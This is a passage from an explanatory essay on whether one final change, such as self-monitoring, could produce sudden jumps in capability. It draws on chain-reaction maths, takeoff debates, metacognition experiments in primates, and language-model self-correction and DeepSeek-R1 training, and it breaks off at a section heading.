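total = 1/(1 − *k*)

The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the process continues until it runs out of material or something stops it.

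Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* uses the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further atoms split by the neutrons from one splitting atom. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. In the final test, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, so it rose about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes that Fermi let the reactor run. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a *k* of 0.9994, at which one splitting atom would lead to about 1,667 splits in all before the reaction died out.

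However, the contrast takes a long time to appear. After 1,000 rounds, the reaction at 0.9994 has produced about 750 events and the one at 1.0006 has produced about 1,370, less than twice as many. After 10,000 rounds, the totals are about 1,660 and 670,000. Crossing the threshold changes the long-run outcome but barely affects the next step. Like an intelligence explosion, this is not strictly a discontinuity, but it fits a human history in which the main effects came long after the change.

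One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay objected that Fermi could name the critical layer because he had a precise theory, and that nobody has such a theory for minds. Yudkowsky conceded part of this. Uranium repeats the same reaction, but a self-improving AI has to find a different improvement each time, so its *k* need not stay constant. Hanson gives this difficulty more weight in *Fund UberTool?*, observing that tools often help to improve one another but that these bursts usually run out quickly. He counts at most three in history that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. In the formula, *k* falls as people use up the easy improvements. A process that starts at 1.2 and loses 0.1 each round produces only about eight events before it dies out.

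The copying threshold in Henrich's account of culture may have the same form. Suppose each person who knows a skill teaches it to one learner, who copies it correctly with probability *p*. The expected number of people in the chain is then 1/(1 − *p*), the same formula as before. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that going from 90 to 95 percent accuracy doubles the expected length of the chain, which by this formula goes from 10 people to 20. The effect can be much larger if each person teaches more than one learner on average, because *k* is then the average number of learners multiplied by *p*. With 1.1 learners each, 90 percent accuracy gives a *k* of 0.99, and a new skill reaches about 100 people before it disappears. At 95 percent, *k* is 1.045, and the skill can spread to everyone.

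Ngo bases his point on Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland's *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012), which used a computer simulation of whole groups rather than individual learners. Each group started with two simple traits. At each of 5,000 steps, the group acquired one of ten basic traits, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. Lewis and Laland treated a high rate of loss as the result of inaccurate copying. Culture built up only if losses made up at most half of all events. The build-up was limited at exactly half, but at 40 percent the number, complexity and usefulness of traits were all far higher. The rate of loss alone explained 75 percent of the variation in their overall measure of culture, while the rate of wholly new inventions had no significant effect.

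The simulation's design determines where this threshold falls. Every event adds or removes one trait, so if a share *r* of events are losses, the average change per event is 1 − 2*r*. That is −0.2 when *r* is 0.6, zero when it is 0.5 and +0.2 when it is 0.4. At +0.2, a group could have 1,000 traits after 5,000 events. The simulation makes it plausible that a modest gain in accuracy could start culture accumulating, but it cannot show where any real species falls on the scale. Lewis and Laland noted that nobody had measured how accurately different species copy.

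Research with people provides some experimental support for this. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes experiments in which chains of volunteers passed on designs for paper airplanes, baskets and hand-axes. Designs were more likely to improve along the chain when volunteers could pass them on by an accurate method, such as teaching or language, and when groups were larger or partly connected.

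### Thresholds in payoff

Ability can also rise smoothly while its usefulness does not. AI Impacts gives the example of a boat that steadily improves until it can reach the next island. As a formula,

usefulness = 0 if ability is below *T*, and *V* if ability is *T* or more

If the island is 100 kilometres away and the boat's range grows from zero by 5 kilometres a year, the boat can't reach any of the island until the end of the twentieth year, when all of it becomes accessible.

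The step appears because there is only one island. With a hundred islands, one at each kilometre, every 5 kilometres of extra range would put five more within reach, and usefulness would rise as smoothly as ability. There would still be a step if most of the islands lay at the same distance, or if the first one were a base from which crews could reach all the others. Language might have been such a base, since someone who can follow an explanation can learn many other skills through it. AI Impacts considers the argument that AI might meet a threshold when it becomes slightly better than people, and finds it weak because people differ widely in skill and a machine's lead or lag will vary from task to task.

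AI Impacts also argues that people who foresee a payoff will spend money to reach it. Suppose existing guns fired at 100 metres per second, and guns were a hundred times as useful just above 500 metres per second as just below. Manufacturers would be willing to develop the faster gun even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. The speed of guns might jump, but the new gun would cost so much more that value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also depends on somebody foreseeing the payoff, which natural selection cannot do, so a payoff threshold should cause a bigger surprise in evolution than in engineering.

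### Ability put to a new use

When a change only redirects latent capability, achievement is still ability multiplied by the share of it that a mind brings to bear. Since ability stays the same,

gain = new share / old share

The share cannot exceed 100 percent, so redirection can multiply achievement by at most 1 divided by the old share. An ape that devoted 1 percent of its ability to technical problems could improve at most a hundredfold, and one that already devoted half could at most double its achievement. Anyone who explains a large jump this way therefore has to show that the old share was very small.

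Redirection resembles the repair of a weak part, because the share is one more factor in a product, but with redirection the ability already exists. Yudkowsky suggests a case from computing in *Hard takeoff*. The processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires about a hundred times a second at best, and he thought hardware had advanced far beyond anyone's understanding of how to make it think. If so, the right software could produce a sudden jump without new hardware. This assumes that fast processors amount to unused thinking ability, which he only suspected.

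Evolution is unlikely to have left an ape with a large amount of completely idle brain tissue, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy and selection tends to remove such tissue when it does nothing. Any latent capability for science in an ape must therefore have served some other purpose.

### Five conditions for a discontinuity

All four mechanisms are also compatible with smooth progress. To see when they produce a jump instead, suppose that over ten years the nine good parts of the ten-part system rose together from 0.8 to 0.9, while the last stayed at 0.1. Success rose from 0.013 to 0.039, or about 0.0025 a year. In the eleventh year the last part rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and success reached 0.349. At the old rate that gain would have taken over 120 years, so AI Impacts would class it as a large discontinuity. If an observer had assumed steady percentage growth instead, the same gain would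 equal about 20 years of progress, which is only a moderate discontinuity.

The jump depends on five conditions. The table shows how success would develop if one of them failed.

| Condition | What it requires | Success over time if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | The other parts are already in place | 0.002, 0.009, 0.036, 0.121, 0.349 |
| No useful halves | Partial versions of the last part are absent or nearly worthless | 0.039, 0.077, 0.116, 0.155, 0.194, 0.232, 0.271, 0.310, 0.349 |
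| Neglect | Nobody has been improving the last part | 0.001, 0.006, 0.028, 0.107, 0.349 |
| No stand-in | People or tools cannot do the last part's job | 0.310, 0.349 |
| A measure that matters | The jump appears in something people care about | 0.353, 0.384 (average over ten jobs) |

Readiness fails if somebody repairs the last part while the other nine are still at 0.5. The repair still multiplies the chance of success by nine, but only from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 570, which few people would notice. As the other parts then improve together, the chance of success climbs steeply but without a jump. Ngo applies similar reasoning to computing power and new ideas in AI. If the two are complements, an idea has a bigger effect when more computing power is available. If they are substitutes, steady growth in computing power keeps progress smooth even though ideas arrive irregularly. His best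 guess is that they used to be substitutes in AI research and may now be complements, though he is very uncertain.

If a partly working part is somewhat useful, improvement can be gradual. Each rise of 0.1 in the last part's quality adds the same 0.039 to success, so there are eight equal steps instead of one jump. Steps fifteen years apart would continue the old trend. With one step a year, progress would still be much faster than before, but observers would have seven years' warning before the last step. A payoff threshold can prevent this gradual improvement by making every version below a certain quality equally useless.

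A large jump requires the weak part to have been neglected, because improving that part raises success the most. With the other nine at 0.9, raising the weak part by 0.01 adds 0.0039 to success, while the same improvement to a good part adds 0.0004. Developers who could improve any part with similar effort would bring the weak one up first and then keep all ten roughly level, as in the third row. A part can stay weak if nobody knows it is missing, if it is very hard to improve, or if whatever drives improvement has a different target, as in Christiano's account of human evolution. AI Impacts infers that someone aiming for human-like success could have made humanlike but somewhat less capable creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains.

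For the fourth row, suppose a person performs the last part and gets it right 80 percent of the time. The combined system already succeeds at a rate of 0.310, and an AI that takes over the person's role raises that rate by only an eighth. Ngo notes that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself. AI Impacts gives the example of navigation, where self-driving cars will bring no jump because drivers already use computers to find their way.

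A stand-in does not help with everything, though. AI Impacts points out that a human driver cannot use the speed of a computer that is fast but cannot drive safely. Suppose an AI does 90 percent of a job a hundred times faster than a person could, and a person does the rest at the usual pace. The whole job goes only about nine times faster than if a person did it all. If the AI then learns to do the last tenth just as fast, the whole job goes a hundred times faster. That is about an elevenfold jump in speed, even though the quality of the work may hardly change.

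The last row of the table covers the case where nine jobs out of ten never needed the missing part. Success at the tenth job rises ninefold, but the average over all ten rises by only 9 percent. Sudden jumps are easy to find on measures that nobody cares about. For example, AI Impacts observes that the first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, and that this jump in the width of flying machines had no social importance.

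A badly chosen measure can also make gradual progress look like a jump. *The Curve of Capability* describes human evolution as a threefold increase in brain size that led from almost no symbolic intelligence to the fully general kind. If we count general symbolic intelligence as either present or absent, some generation has to be the first to have it, however gradually its components developed. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the problem for AI in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they note that AlphaGo shocked the world by beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, yet researchers could afterwards draw graphs showing that the underlying methods had been improving all along. Economic output clearly matters, but *What role should evolutionary analogies play* warns that even with this measure, it can be hard to tell a real break from random noise.

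### How evolution could meet the conditions

The neglect condition is easy for evolution to meet, because selection is never directed at technology. The condition about partial versions is harder to meet, because every version of a part has to help its owner, but a jump requires the early versions to be nearly worthless.

Both can be true if the early versions were useful for something else. Biologists call such a part an exaptation or preadaptation, and the feathers in Tattersall's comparison are an example. Suppose that over a million years selection raised the tenth part from 0.1 to 0.9 because it helped apes predict their rivals. Toolmaking made no use of this part, so its value for toolmaking stayed at 0.1. Although every part evolved gradually, a slight change that connects this one to toolmaking then raises success at toolmaking from 0.039 to 0.349 in one step.

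The first ape with the connection need not have gained much. If perfect toolmaking would have given an individual 5 percent more surviving children, this change would have given about 1.5 percent more. In the model by de Boer and colleagues, mutations with an advantage that small are common, but each has about a 1.5 percent chance of spreading to everyone. On average, the mutation would have to arise about 65 times before it spread. If individuals made the connection by learning, no mutation would be needed.

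Useful special cases can also keep evolution from ever finding the general ability. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually these tricks cover nearly everything in their environment, and general addition no longer gives a reproductive advantage. If the tricks handle 95 percent of the sums a creature meets, general addition can help with only the other 5 percent. If the creature then moves somewhere with different sums, the value of general addition could rise sharply without any further change in the brain.

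Abilities that depend on other people face a further obstacle. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why culture is common, but cultural evolution is rare*, found that the conditions under which a capacity for cumulative culture can first evolve are much narrower than those under which it can persist once common. A talent for learning complicated traditions is useless to someone who has none to learn. In the earlier example, where a skill spread with a *k* of 1.045, suppose only one person in a hundred has the talent. Then only one learner in a hundred can learn the skill, *k* falls to about 0.01, and the skill dies with its inventor. If the inventor teaches only close relatives, half of whom share the talent, *k* is about 0.52, and the skill reaches two people on average.

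Simpler forms of social learning may have provided a way round this. *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture* (1998) proposes that our ancestors first came to rely more on simple social learning, which was useful by itself and prepared them for complex traditions. A later simulation, in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, supports the idea. When nearly everyone already learned from others, large brains and reliance on social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85 percent accurate. Copying had to be almost perfect if the population started out learning alone, which is described in the paper as more realistic. According to the paper, the simulation's assumptions were unfavourable to social learning and may have exaggerated how accurate copying had to be.

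Ngo gives rough odds on what most kept other species from developing advanced cultural skills. He puts 40 percent on the skills not being very useful until an animal's other abilities are close to human, 45 percent on the possibility that they would have been useful but selection did not directly favour them, and 15 percent on their being too complex for such animals to acquire. Ngo says these are guesses, but the difference between the first two explanations matters for AI. If cultural skills were of little use until other abilities were nearly human, AI could meet the same abrupt rise in usefulness however well its developers choose their aims. If selection simply did not favour the skills directly, developers who aim at usefulness from the start could find the same improvements earlier and in smaller steps.

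## Could self-modelling have been the final change in humans?

Reflection, Yudkowsky's first candidate, covers at least three abilities. A creature may have a model of itself, monitor its thinking (for example, by judging whether a memory is reliable), or control its thinking by changing course when something seems wrong. Psychologists refer to monitoring and control together as metacognition. Any of the three abilities could in principle have been the final change, but an animal with one need not have the others.

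The usual account of how monitoring and control of one's own thinking are related comes from the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, who in 1990 divided thinking into two levels. The object level does the ordinary work, such as recalling a word or adding up a bill. The meta-level contains a simplified model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the model, and control is the flow of instructions back down to start, continue, change or stop the work. Robert Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), gives the example of a student who finds that she has forgotten some definitions (monitoring) and studies them again (control). The self-model can be very crude here, since a single signal that a memory is weak would be enough.

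A person or animal can have some of these abilities without others. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, describe skilled typists whose next keystroke is slightly slower after a mistake. This slowing is automatic, and experimenters can separate it from the typist's ability to report the mistake. Rhesus monkeys do well on tests of memory monitoring but do not normally recognise themselves in a mirror without training. People often know that they underestimate how long a job will take, but keep doing it.

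### What self-monitoring could add

The most obvious benefit is catching errors. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and monitoring catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors. (Here *e* is an error rate, not the mathematical constant.) A single uncaught error ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then

success = (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*

Setting this to one half gives the length of task that the creature finishes half the time. When errors are rare, it is approximately

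*n* = ln 2 / (*e*(1 − *c*))

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The table uses an error rate of one step in a hundred.

| Share of errors caught | Steps finished half the time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 139 |
| 0.9 | 693 |
| 0.95 | 1,386 |
| 0.99 | 6,931 |

The gains become enormous as *c* approaches 1, but they grow smoothly. If *c* rose from 0 to 0.9 in ninety equal steps, even the most valuable step, the last one from 0.89 to 0.90, would lengthen the task by only 10 percent. Achievement would therefore jump only if *c* itself jumped.

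A creature could also reach 693 steps without any monitoring if it made one error in a thousand steps instead of one in a hundred, so long and complicated plans are not by themselves evidence of reflection. Poor monitoring can also do harm. If a creature catches 90 percent of its errors but spoils one correct step in a hundred by "correcting" it, its total failure rate is 0.011 per step. The longest plan it can finish half the time is then 63 steps, which is shorter than if it never checked.

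Monitoring can also help a mind choose between methods. Suppose one method solves 90 percent of spatial problems and 30 percent of verbal ones, and another does the reverse. On an even mix, a mind that picks a method at random solves 60 percent, and a mind that knows which method suits which problem solves 90 percent. Knowing when to stop can help more. If each attempt at a problem succeeds one time in ten, ten attempts include at least one success 65 percent of the time, but a mind benefits only if it can tell which attempt succeeded.

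Planning one's own future thinking requires a self-model that can predict one's behaviour, as well as a signal of doubt. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast because he could predict what he would do when he heard the Sirens. Someone who writes a reminder uses the same sort of self-model to predict that they might forget.

### Monkeys that can decline a test

If reflection was the final change in humans, *c* should be near zero in other primates and high in people. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested this kind of monitoring in two monkeys. A monkey saw an image, waited, and then had to pick it out from four. Hampton lengthened the wait until the monkeys were forgetting fairly often. On two thirds of the trials, after the wait but before the four images appeared, the monkey could choose to take the test or decline it. If it took the test, it won a favourite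 food for a correct answer. If it declined, it always received a less attractive food. On the other trials it had to take the test.

Comparing the monkey's scores on chosen and forced tests shows whether it knows what it remembers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it remembers the image 60 percent of the time and otherwise guesses, with a one-in-four chance of being right. It will score 70 percent on forced tests. It will also score 70 percent on chosen tests if it declines tests at random, but 100 percent if it declines whenever it has forgotten.

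Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take. They declined more often after long waits, and they declined the great majority of tests when he left out the image at the start, so that there was nothing to remember.

Many researchers objected that animals could pass such tests through simple learning. The earliest study, of a dolphin in 1995, was open to this objection. The dolphin had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, and it could press a third paddle to swap a hard trial for an easy one. It used the third paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, where it made most of its mistakes. But it may have learned that tones in that range rarely brought a reward. It may have learned to press the third paddle whenever it noticed itself hesitating. Or it may have pressed the third paddle by default when it had no strong urge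 to press either of the other two.

Hampton's experiment deals with most of this. His monkeys saw new images every day, so they could not have learned which ones to avoid. They chose before seeing the test, so they had nothing to hesitate over and no competing answer to give. He conceded that a monkey might have learned to recognise when it was generally inattentive, though seeing an image would then have to make it attentive. He concluded only tentatively that the monkeys were looking inward. *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011) repeated the approach with six monkeys and more changes of task, which makes learned cues a less likely explanation.

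Other experimenters asked for the judgement after the answer. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment in which Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace showed monkeys six pictures one after another, then nine together, only one of which they had seen before. After touching a picture, the monkey chose between two icons. One gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, and the other gave a small reward either way. Monkeys chose the risky icon more often when they had answered correctly. Hampton points out that they also took longer over their wrong answers, so they might have based their choice of icon on how quickly they had answered.

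*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews studies in which researchers disrupted part of a monkey's prefrontal cortex. The monkeys performed the basic task as well as before, but their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. In one of these experiments, they used their reaction times to judge their confidence only while the region was disrupted, which suggests that they normally had better information.

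Learning is also an unlikely explanation when an animal gets only one try. Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos gave 120 semi-wild rhesus monkeys one trial each. As Scientific American reported, a researcher hid food in a single tube or in one of two tubes that met in a V, and half the monkeys could see where it went. Monkeys that had not seen where the food went tended to go first to the point of the V, where they could look into both tubes.

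Some philosophers and psychologists still doubt that any of this is metacognition. A monkey may be uncertain without knowing it, and may simply be reacting to a feeling of anxiety. This question is important for studying consciousness but matters less here, because the length of task a creature can finish depends on how many errors it catches, however it catches them.

### Apes that look before they choose

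Researchers have mostly tested great apes with a task that Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter introduced in 2001. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen. The ape may choose only one tube, but it can bend down and look through them first. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all look more often when they have not seen the experimenter hide the food.

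Apes also take into account how hard it is to look. When experimenters made looking harder, apes largely stopped checking tubes whose contents they already knew but kept checking when they did not know. When the food was better, they checked more, even when they did not need to, much as a person might check twice for a passport before an important journey. An ape that was just searching until it saw food would have no reason to behave differently depending on whether it already knew what was in a tube.

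Apes do less well when they must judge before they can see the problem. In experiments, orangutans and gorillas could take a guaranteed grape instead of trying to remember which cup held two. Many took the safe grape when it made sense to, but only one animal in each experiment did so when it had to decide before the memory test. Apes also rarely work out that food must be in the last tube after finding the others empty.

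A newer experiment by Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues, which Subias and colleagues also describe, compared chimpanzees with children. Each participant chose between two boxes, one of which held a larger reward. The experimenters then turned the boxes to show the rewards through lenses that made the smaller one look bigger. Chimpanzees and five-year-olds responded by looking into the boxes from above before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not. In a second version, a partner who had seen inside the boxes pointed to the box the participant had not chosen. Children of both ages checked again, while the chimpanzees ignored the partner.

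On the physical version, adult chimpanzees questioned their own beliefs more readily than three-year-old children did, but the chimpanzees did not treat another individual's disagreement as a reason to doubt themselves. The children's advantage was social, as it was in the earlier test battery.

### A part that comes in degrees

Subias and colleagues rate the evidence for metacognition as high for chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and rhesus monkeys, moderate for bonobos, baboons, two other macaque species and capuchin monkeys, and low for lemurs. Capuchins often look into tubes they don't need to check, including transparent ones. When looking becomes harder, they look less often, whether or not looking would be useful. However, they did better when there were fewer places to search.

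These ratings partly reflect how much testing each species has had. A "high" rating requires success on several kinds of test with proper controls, and researchers have given bonobos only one kind. Lemurs rely heavily on smell, and the only study of them used visual tests. The differences between species could therefore shrink as the tests improve, although the existing results from rhesus monkeys will still stand.

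This evidence rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which an ape brain lacked self-monitoring and a final change supplied it. Our ancestors separated from those of rhesus monkeys more than 20 million years ago. If both inherited the ability, it is far older than any sudden rise of humans, and monkeys have had it all that time without developing technology. One condition for a jump is that early versions of the last part are nearly worthless. The evidence counts against this too, because a monkey that knows it has forgotten where the food is can go and look for it.

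Human self-monitoring might be so much better than an ape's that the difference in degree has the same effect as adding a new part. These experiments don't show how large that difference is, because none of them measures *c* over a long chain of reasoning. The other remaining possibility is that humans do something with self-monitoring that other animals cannot do at all.

### Telling others how sure one is

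In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) distinguish automatic self-monitoring, which many animals use to manage their own behaviour, from a slower, conscious kind that is probably unique to humans. Conscious monitoring puts information about one's own thinking into a form that other people can use. For example, one hunter can tell another that he saw a rabbit and that he got a good look at it. They propose that this ability evolved because it helped people act together, and that its use in private thought was a by-product.

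The benefit to a group is measurable. Bahador Bahrami and colleagues, in *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), had pairs of people decide which of two displays contained a faint target. In their model, each person has a sensitivity, *s*, which is higher the better they detect small differences. If both people report how confident they are and go with the more confident view, the pair's sensitivity is

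*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

Two equally good observers together are about 1.4 times as sensitive as either alone. If one is less than about 41 percent as sensitive as the other, the pair does worse than its better member alone. Bahrami and colleagues found this pattern in experiments. Extending the formula to ten equally good observers with independent errors makes the group about 3.2 times as sensitive as one observer.

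A gain of that size would not be enough to explain achievements like reaching the moon, but people could gain more by sharing how confident they are, because this would improve what they copy. Suppose a learner can copy a skill from one of two teachers, one who gets it right 95 percent of the time and one who gets it right 75 percent of the time. Choosing at random gives 85 percent accuracy, so if every generation faces the same choice, a chain of learners lasts about seven people on average. If the teachers can say how sure they are, and their confidence is well founded, learners can choose the better one, and the average rises to 20. Where each person teaches several others, this improvement could take a group past the threshold at which culture accumulates.

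Shea and colleagues admit that the evidence for their proposal is limited. They predict that partners will do worse on a new joint task if they can't discuss their confidence than if they can't discuss the task itself. They also suggest a test in which an animal first learns to bet when it feels sure of an answer, then has to learn to bet when it feels unsure instead. An animal whose confidence triggers the bet automatically should fail, while one that can work out what the feeling means should succeed.

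If the proposal is right, reflection would fit the children's lead on social tasks better than it first seemed. It would fit better still if people understood themselves and others through the same mechanism. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed that self-modelling grew out of modelling others. However, *Inferences regarding oneself and others in the human brain* (Suzuki, 2022) discusses a study that found distinct regions of the medial prefrontal cortex for judging one's own confidence and another person's. Separate regions could still share an evolutionary origin, but the finding doesn't support the idea of a single new mechanism.

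### Learning to read one's own mind

Heyes and colleagues argue that people learn conscious self-monitoring from each other. A child has to tell uncertainty apart from other feelings, such as fear, and learn what it means and how to express it. Parents and teachers help with this, often without intending to. Heyes and colleagues suggest that even peekaboo may help, because the child is alternately sure and unsure where a face is and hears words for both states.

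Their best evidence is that experience can reverse how people interpret a feeling. People tend to believe statements that are easy to take in. When experimenters showed volunteers false statements that were easy to read and true ones that were hard to read, the volunteers began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In another study, people who received feedback on their confidence in a visual task also became better at judging their own accuracy in a memory task, so they had learned something general.

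These experiments show that culture can adjust self-monitoring in people who already have it, but not that culture created it. Heyes and colleagues acknowledge less evidence for their stronger claim that better ways of monitoring spread through cultural selection. They know of no study comparing how accurately people in different cultures judge their own performance, and no twin study of how far that accuracy is inherited.

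If self-modelling was a learned skill, it would avoid some of the difficulties that a late mutation faces, as an invented language would. This would also explain why two-year-olds have no advantage on physical problems, since conscious self-monitoring continues to develop into adolescence. But the skill would probably have improved gradually, as other traditions do. A chimpanzee group without the tradition also could not acquire it by changing one part of the brain. The larger change would have been whatever allowed humans to learn so much from one another.

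### Room to think about thinking

In *The Rise of Homo sapiens* (2009), the psychologist Frederick Coolidge and the archaeologist Thomas Wynn argue that a small genetic change increased our working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it while ignoring distractions. They think Neanderthals were as good as we are at skills learned through long practice, such as making stone tools, but worse at planning and at handling new problems.

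Of the explanations considered here, this one comes closest to a missing gear, and it suggests how *c* could jump. Suppose a task requires a creature to keep four things in mind, and checking its own work requires a fifth. A creature that can hold only four can do the task but can't check it. If it could hold five, it might catch 90 percent of its errors, and the length of task it can finish would rise from 69 steps to 693. Some evidence suggests that monitoring does compete for space in this way. Subias and colleagues report that monkeys given a second task to do at the same time became worse at judging their own answers but no worse at giving them.

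The jump would occur only in tasks that previously filled working memory exactly. The improvement across everything a creature does would look much smoother, as with other gains in capacity.

The archaeological evidence for a late increase is also open to doubt. Coolidge and Wynn look for activities that require planning over long periods, such as setting traps, which work while the trapper is away. Traps are made of wood and cord, which rarely survive, so the oldest known traps may be much later than the first ones. At Sibudu Cave in South Africa, Lyn Wadley found the bones of many small forest animals that are hard to hunt with spears, and inferred that people were using snares there more than 60,000 years ago. As with Klein's mutation, nobody has identified the gene responsible for the increase.

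### How much difference does it make?

Schools have tested the effects of teaching pupils to monitor themselves by setting goals, questioning their own understanding and checking their work. Hester de Boer and colleagues combined the results of 48 such programmes in *Long-term effects of metacognitive strategy instruction on student academic performance* (2018). Pupils who took part scored half a standard deviation higher than others at the end, and 0.63 standard deviations higher in follow-up tests. A gain of half a standard deviation would move an average pupil to about 31st in a class of 100.

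If half of the untrained pupils pass a test, about 69 percent of the trained ones would pass it. We can roughly compare this with the error formula by treating these figures as a single pupil's chances of finishing a long task. Training would then have removed nearly half of the uncaught errors, and the pupil could finish tasks almost twice as long. That is a large effect for a school programme, but far smaller than the tenfold gain from raising *c* from 0 to 0.9.

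Training studies probably understate the value of self-monitoring, because every pupil in them already had a good deal of it. Brain injuries show what happens when people lose some. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess (1991) studied three patients with frontal lobe damage who still did well on intelligence tests. When asked to run a few simple errands in a shopping street, the patients could do each part of the job, but they worked inefficiently, broke the rules they had been given and left errands unfinished.

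The effects of injury, however, probably overstate the value of self-monitoring. These patients had grown up with it and built their other habits around it, so losing it disrupted those habits too.

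## What happened when AI systems gained self-monitoring?

Unlike researchers studying monkeys or injured patients, AI developers can train self-monitoring into a system that otherwise stays much the same, and then measure the difference. They have come closest to doing this with reasoning models. An ordinary language model learns to predict the next piece of text from a vast amount of writing. To make a reasoning model, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and the attempts that earn a reward become more likely. The model writes out long working before it answers, and often checks a step, finds a mistake and starts again. OpenAI released an early example, o1-preview, in September 2024.

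### Asking a model to check its work

Before reasoning models, asking a language model to check its work often made the work worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for mistakes, and answer again. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5 percent correct to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. It answered 200 problems, so the first review must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones. Meta's Llama 2 fell from 62.0 to 36.5 percent over two reviews. GPT-3.5 lost half its score on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Rewording the review request did not help.

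Other researchers had reported gains from self-correction, but in some of those studies the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing. With that help, GPT-4 rose from 95.5 to 97.5 percent, correcting four of its nine errors without changing any right answers to wrong ones. It could sometimes do better on a second attempt but could not tell when it needed one. Some of the gain came from the multiple-choice format, since learning that one option is wrong improves the next guess. Still, the result roughly fits the missing-gear hypothesis, in which a system has useful ability but lacks the monitoring it needs to use it.

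### How training produced checking

Reinforcement learning supplied some of that monitoring, although nobody showed the models how to check. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a detailed account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its engineers started from a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it into a system they named R1-Zero. They told the model to reason before answering but gave it no examples of good reasoning. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and a program gave each one a reward, *r*, for a correct final answer and the right format. The training then made each response more or less likely according to its advantage:

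*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.9. If none is correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Any habit that appears more often in correct responses than in wrong ones will therefore spread, whether or not the engineers thought of it.

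DeepSeek's R1-Zero came to check its work more often during training. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek puts the cost of this training at about $202,000 in computer time, excluding the base model.

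Most of the change was gradual. DeepSeek describes a sudden "aha moment" when the model began to write "wait" far more often. The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum response length, and they attribute a jump in accuracy and length at that step to the new limit. The higher limit may also have led the model to write "wait" more often, so the episode is weak evidence of a sudden change in how it reasoned.

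A word count also cannot show that the checks worked. R1-Zero's scores by problem difficulty are more informative. The model quickly reached 90 to 95 percent on the easier problems and stayed there, while on the hardest it climbed from about 55 to 90 percent. If hard problems need more steps, the error-catching formula predicts this pattern, because catching errors matters most in long tasks. But the formula predicts the same pattern if the model simply made fewer errors.

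None of this required much of a self-model. A system can reread its own written calculation as if someone else had written it, and finding a contradiction is enough to show that the calculation contains an error.

The benefits were also uneven. DeepSeek built its ordinary model, V3, and its finished reasoning model, R1, on the same base model, so comparing their scores gives a rough idea of what the reasoning training added. R1 also had other training, which may account for part of the difference.

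| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024), percent correct | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Contest programming (Codeforces), percentile among human entrants | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), percent correct | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), percent solved | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA), percent correct | 24.9 | 30.1 |
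| Knowledge of many subjects (MMLU), percent correct | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| Following instructions about format (IFEval), percent correct | 86.1 | 83.3 |

R1 made two thirds fewer errors than V3 on the mathematics contest, but only a fifth fewer on the test of general knowledge. Checking helps when a problem has many steps and a mistake leaves a visible contradiction, but it does little for a model that never learned the relevant fact. DeepSeek also had very little training data for software engineering and expected R1's successor to do better in that area.

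### Why one model improved and another did not

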